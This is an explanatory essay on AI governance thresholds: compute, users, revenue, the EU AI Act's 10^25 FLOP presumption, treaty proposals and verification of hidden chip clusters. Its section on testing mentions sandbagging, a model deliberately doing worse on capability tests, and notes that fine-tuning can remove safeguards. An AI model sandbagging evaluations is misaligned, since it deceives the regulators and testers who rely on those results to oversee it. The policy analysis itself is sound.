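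Running a popular model takes a lot of compute in total. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that a single request takes far less compute than training, but that all requests together can take several orders of magnitude more. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a training-to-inference compute ratio of about one to four and predicts that inference's share will grow. It warns that policymakers who leave out inference may underestimate a model's impact.

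In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that if developers improve their systems mainly by using more compute for inference, the consequences depend on whether that compute goes to serving customers or to a more complex training programme inside the laboratory. If it goes to customers, Ord expects the first human-level models to have less impact and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to matter somewhat less. This is probably because each copy would be expensive to run, so the weights would be of little use without many chips. In that case, a limit on running compute would restrict harms from both kinds of model. If the compute goes into training, a regulator who counts the compute used for reinforcement learning attempts and synthetic data already includes much of it.

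Regulators have tools for monitoring use, but these work best on people who do not try hard to evade them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and finds that commercial providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen. None is adequate against a state that runs the models itself. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, although a provider's controls on its own platform may still work.

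One such tool is requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are. This is easier for training, where a few large customers book long jobs, than for inference, where software sends huge numbers of small requests. A fraudster can also split the requests across many accounts, and monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy. A criminal who owns 40 chips doesn't need a cloud company. So although inference compute is the right kind of quantity to measure for fraud, a threshold on it would mostly cover large, legitimate services. Laws against the fraud itself are probably more useful.

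### Measuring the company

A law can also base a threshold on a property of the company, such as its revenue or research spending. Revenue from AI services roughly tracks how much customers use a company's models, but it leaves out free use, copies that other people run from downloaded weights, and the company's own use. For AI that speeds up AI research, research spending is a better measure, and research compute is better still because it excludes salaries and buildings.

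Bommasani and colleagues advise against general company-level thresholds. Small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, as DeepSeek did, and some leading AI developers have few employees. A test of size alone would also include large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. California's law excludes those large companies by applying its $500 million revenue test only to companies that already have a frontier model. But a small company with a very capable model still has only the law's lighter duties.

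The number of users is more closely related to harm than revenue is. The EU's AI Act lists it among the criteria for classifying a model, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use it. Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with the number of users to cover the most widely used models. But nobody knows this number until after release, and the developer of an open-weight model may never know it.

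### What regulators can know before training

A duty can't depend on a number that nobody knows yet.

| Quantity | When it is first available | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | As an estimate, before training | Cloud companies and others who monitor chips |
| Capability | During and after training | Testers with access to the model |
| Compute used to run the model | After the model is in use | Whoever operates the chips |
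| Number of users | After release | The provider, but often nobody for open-weight models |

A licence or ban on training has to take effect before the run begins, so it must be based on a quantity the developer can estimate in advance. If a law prohibited training a model above a certain capability, the developer might find out only at the end of the run that it had broken the law. A duty at release, such as adding safeguards or restricting access, can depend on a capability test because the model already exists.

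Forecasts based on effective compute could narrow this gap, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use that measure yet, partly because outsiders would struggle to check it. Without outside checks, companies may decide that a rule doesn't apply to them. According to Bommasani and colleagues, an earlier AI rule in New York let companies make that decision themselves, and many concluded they had nothing to report.

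### Treaties that would ban large training runs

Proposals for international treaties show why the timing matters, since they would prohibit some training altogether. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Four state a limit on training compute: those from Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre, and a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. The institute's draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

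| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Cluster speed banned above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | No ban, but monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 |

The highest compute threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. Limiting computing speed helps enforce a limit on total compute because it makes the total take longer to exceed. A cluster running at a full 10^19 FLOP/s would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, while one running at 10^20 FLOP/s would take about four months.

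Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They also want to stop before a dangerous model exists, because once one does, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how developers train new ones. Their limit of 10^24 FLOP is below the compute used to train some models that were already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. They set it that low partly because better training methods could produce more capable models with the same compute.

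The draft also uses capability tests for some training runs. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to approve the training code and could ask for copies of the model during training. If the copies showed worrying capabilities, the inspectors could pause the run. Above 10^24, a good test result would not help the developer. The draft treats any unauthorised run of that size as an attempt to build superintelligence, although officials could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

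A cap on compute doesn't stop capability from rising, so the draft also bans research into better training methods and allows only approved techniques in the monitored runs. The low limit makes enforcement harder. Suppose a state hides 10,000 H100s, each achieving half its rated speed for 16-bit numbers. They would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days but need more than six years to reach 10^27.

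Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images can usually reveal a data centre with 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment is large and unusual. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner tries to hide them. Outsiders can check compute well at data centres they know about, but to enforce a ban at 10^24 FLOP they would also have to find the others.

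### The case for two stages

Most AI laws are milder than these treaties. They let developers train large models but impose more requirements if the models turn out to be dangerous. Heim and Koessler propose doing this in two stages. A developer whose planned run exceeds a compute threshold notifies the regulator, secures the model and tests it. The test results determine which safeguards the developer must keep or add, and it can drop the precautions if the model proves harmless.

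The main argument for a filter is the cost of testing. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and a thorough test for dangerous capabilities costs $500,000. Testing them all would cost $500 million, while testing only the 30 with the most training compute would cost $15 million. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that mandatory tests for every model would put many start-ups out of business. A high compute threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to test, because training above it is expensive.

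*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats compute as a filter and a trigger for closer examination. It adds that courts could use compute even without a formal threshold, for example as a sign that a developer should have foreseen a harm. Bommasani and colleagues agree that compute should not be used alone. They ask how well a quantity matches the purpose of the rule, when it becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on timing, ease of measurement and verification but poorly on matching the rule's purpose, while capability does the reverse. They also want regulators to be able to replace the measure as well as change the number.

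California's law has no second stage that releases a developer from its duties. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier model, and its developer keeps the same reporting duties, even if tests show that the model is harmless.

### How the EU's presumption works

The EU's rule is closer to a two-stage test. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act then presumes that the model is among the most advanced and classifies it as having systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can also present evidence that the model does not belong in this category despite its training compute. If the Commission accepts the evidence, the extra duties no longer apply.

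The Commission can also cover a model below the threshold by designating it as having equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria such as benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses. Capability can therefore move a model into or out of the category, which makes the EU's filter less rigid than a plain cutoff.

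The provider bears the burden of proof, which is sensible because it knows the model best. But a provider that wants to escape the duties has reason to make its model look weak. Commercial pressure offers some protection, because customers and investors reward high scores, and a company would find it awkward to advertise a model as one of the best while telling the Commission that it is not. This pressure is weaker for dangerous skills that no customer pays for, such as knowledge of pathogens.

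A provider could also rebut the presumption for a model that has fallen behind its rivals but can still help someone make a weapon. To prevent this, the regulator would need a test for that capability.

### Objections to using compute as a filter

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the objections of Sara Hooker, who headed the company's research group, Cohere For AI. She argues that thresholds work well where the measure is closely tied to the harm, such as low birth weight in medicine. In AI, data quality, fine-tuning and better design can all raise capability without much more compute, and a model's risk also depends on how people use it. One of the paper's examples is Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but performs worse than the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

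The example is less striking in terms of compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, Falcon would have taken about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Training the small version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 7 × 10^23, so the gap in compute is a factor of five or six, compared with 22 in parameters. Both models are below the EU threshold. Still, the example shows that more compute does not guarantee a better model.

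Transformer replied in 2024 that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, whatever smaller models could do. That reply is weaker now, because McCandlish and Sacks have said that some of Anthropic's frontier models in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations while rivals used about 10^27. If they are right, a filter set just below the largest runs would miss some of the best models.

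Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, objects that compute thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute, which they already want to do because compute costs money. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, contrasts this with bank regulation. US law regulates large banks more strictly, but banks generally want to grow. Ball also sees no good way to adjust the threshold, since a rising one misses capable smaller developers and a fixed one eventually covers much of the industry.

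Heim and Koessler answer that a developer who cuts compute without finding a better method gets a weaker and usually less dangerous model. Developers who find a better method often use the saved compute to train a more capable model, and the largest runs have kept using more compute. Ball's objection therefore matters most for companies just above a threshold, which can escape all the duties by cutting compute slightly. The objection is also stronger against a threshold that imposes costly duties than against one that triggers a test. Ball would still allow reporting requirements for the largest runs, but would rely mainly on existing law and on technical standards for testing.

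In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo raised the concern that thresholds assume progress comes mainly from larger pretraining runs. Reports at the time suggested that gains from these runs were shrinking and that companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. The acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 shows that pretraining had not reached its limit. But reasoning models did improve capability in ways that pretraining compute does not measure, so this part of the concern remains. Transformer suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or covering any model as capable as those above the threshold.

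Caputo also expects the EU's 10^25 presumption to act as the real cutoff, because the Commission has limited staff and can't evaluate every general-purpose model. If so, the Commission would rarely use its power to designate models below that threshold. The flexibility of the two-stage rule therefore depends on how many models the Commission can examine each year.

### What the tests miss

Even a well-staffed regulator can misjudge a model's capabilities at the second stage. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but showing that a model lacks one is much harder. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in how testers phrase a request can greatly change the result. Developers can choose tests their models are likely to fail, and a model may deliberately do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging.

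A model can also improve after the test. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other changes after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. They recommend that testers apply such improvements themselves to bring out a model's full capability, and retest the model periodically, so that the safeguards can reflect what users may eventually get from it.

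A two-stage rule imposes its strictest duties only on models that both stages flag, so a dangerous model avoids those duties if either stage misses it. If 80 percent of dangerous models are above the compute threshold and the tests identify 80 percent of those, only 64 percent face the strictest duties. The US chip controls of 2022 had the same weakness.

Testing a few models below the compute threshold would help little if the regulator chose them at random. If five of 1,000 such models were dangerous, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of the five only about 23 percent of the time. Testing the 50 with the highest scores on public benchmarks would work better. These scores are too crude to prove that a model is safe, but they cost little to obtain and are available at release, and most developers want them to be high.

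### Three models under three rules

Example models show how the rules differ. On the reference scale used earlier, a standard model trained with 10^26 FLOP scores 150, and every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 150 and the compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP. The large model's developer used poor data, so the model performs like a standard model trained with a twentieth of its compute. The distilled model learned from a larger model that its developer never released.

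| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Compute-only rule | Capability-only rule | Two-stage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large weak model | 2 × 10^26 | 140 | Full duties | Test, then no duties | Test, then no duties |
| Small efficient model | 10^23 | 130 | No duties | Test, then no duties | No duties |
| Distilled strong model | 2 × 10^25 | 153 | No duties | Test, then full duties | No duties |

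The compute-only rule is wrong about two of the three models, because it burdens the large weak one and misses the distilled one, which is the only dangerous model. The capability-only rule is right about all three, but it requires testing every model, however small, and could not have stopped any of the training runs. The two-stage rule requires only one test and spares both harmless models, but it also misses the distilled one.

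With the EU's threshold of 10^25, the two-stage rule would test the large model and the distilled one and classify all three models correctly. A distilled model trained with 8 × 10^24 would still escape unless the regulator designated it separately or counted part of its teacher's compute. The regulator would be more likely to notice it if the law also covered unreleased models, because the teacher would then have been tested.

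These results assume that the tests are accurate. If the testers examined the large model without the improvements that Heim and Koessler describe, adding improvements worth 5 to 20 times the compute could raise its score by 7 to 13 points, from 140 to between 147 and 153. That might make the model dangerous after the regulator had lifted the duties on it. To guard against this, the regulator could lift the duties only for models that score below 137, or require a better test.

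For fraud, the small efficient model may be the most worrying of the three. If both developers trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the small model has about 29 billion parameters and the large one has 1.3 trillion, so the same chips could produce about 45 times as much text with the small one. A score of 130 may be enough to write convincing scams. None of the three rules imposes a lasting duty for this model, and a lower training threshold would not limit how many copies a criminal runs.
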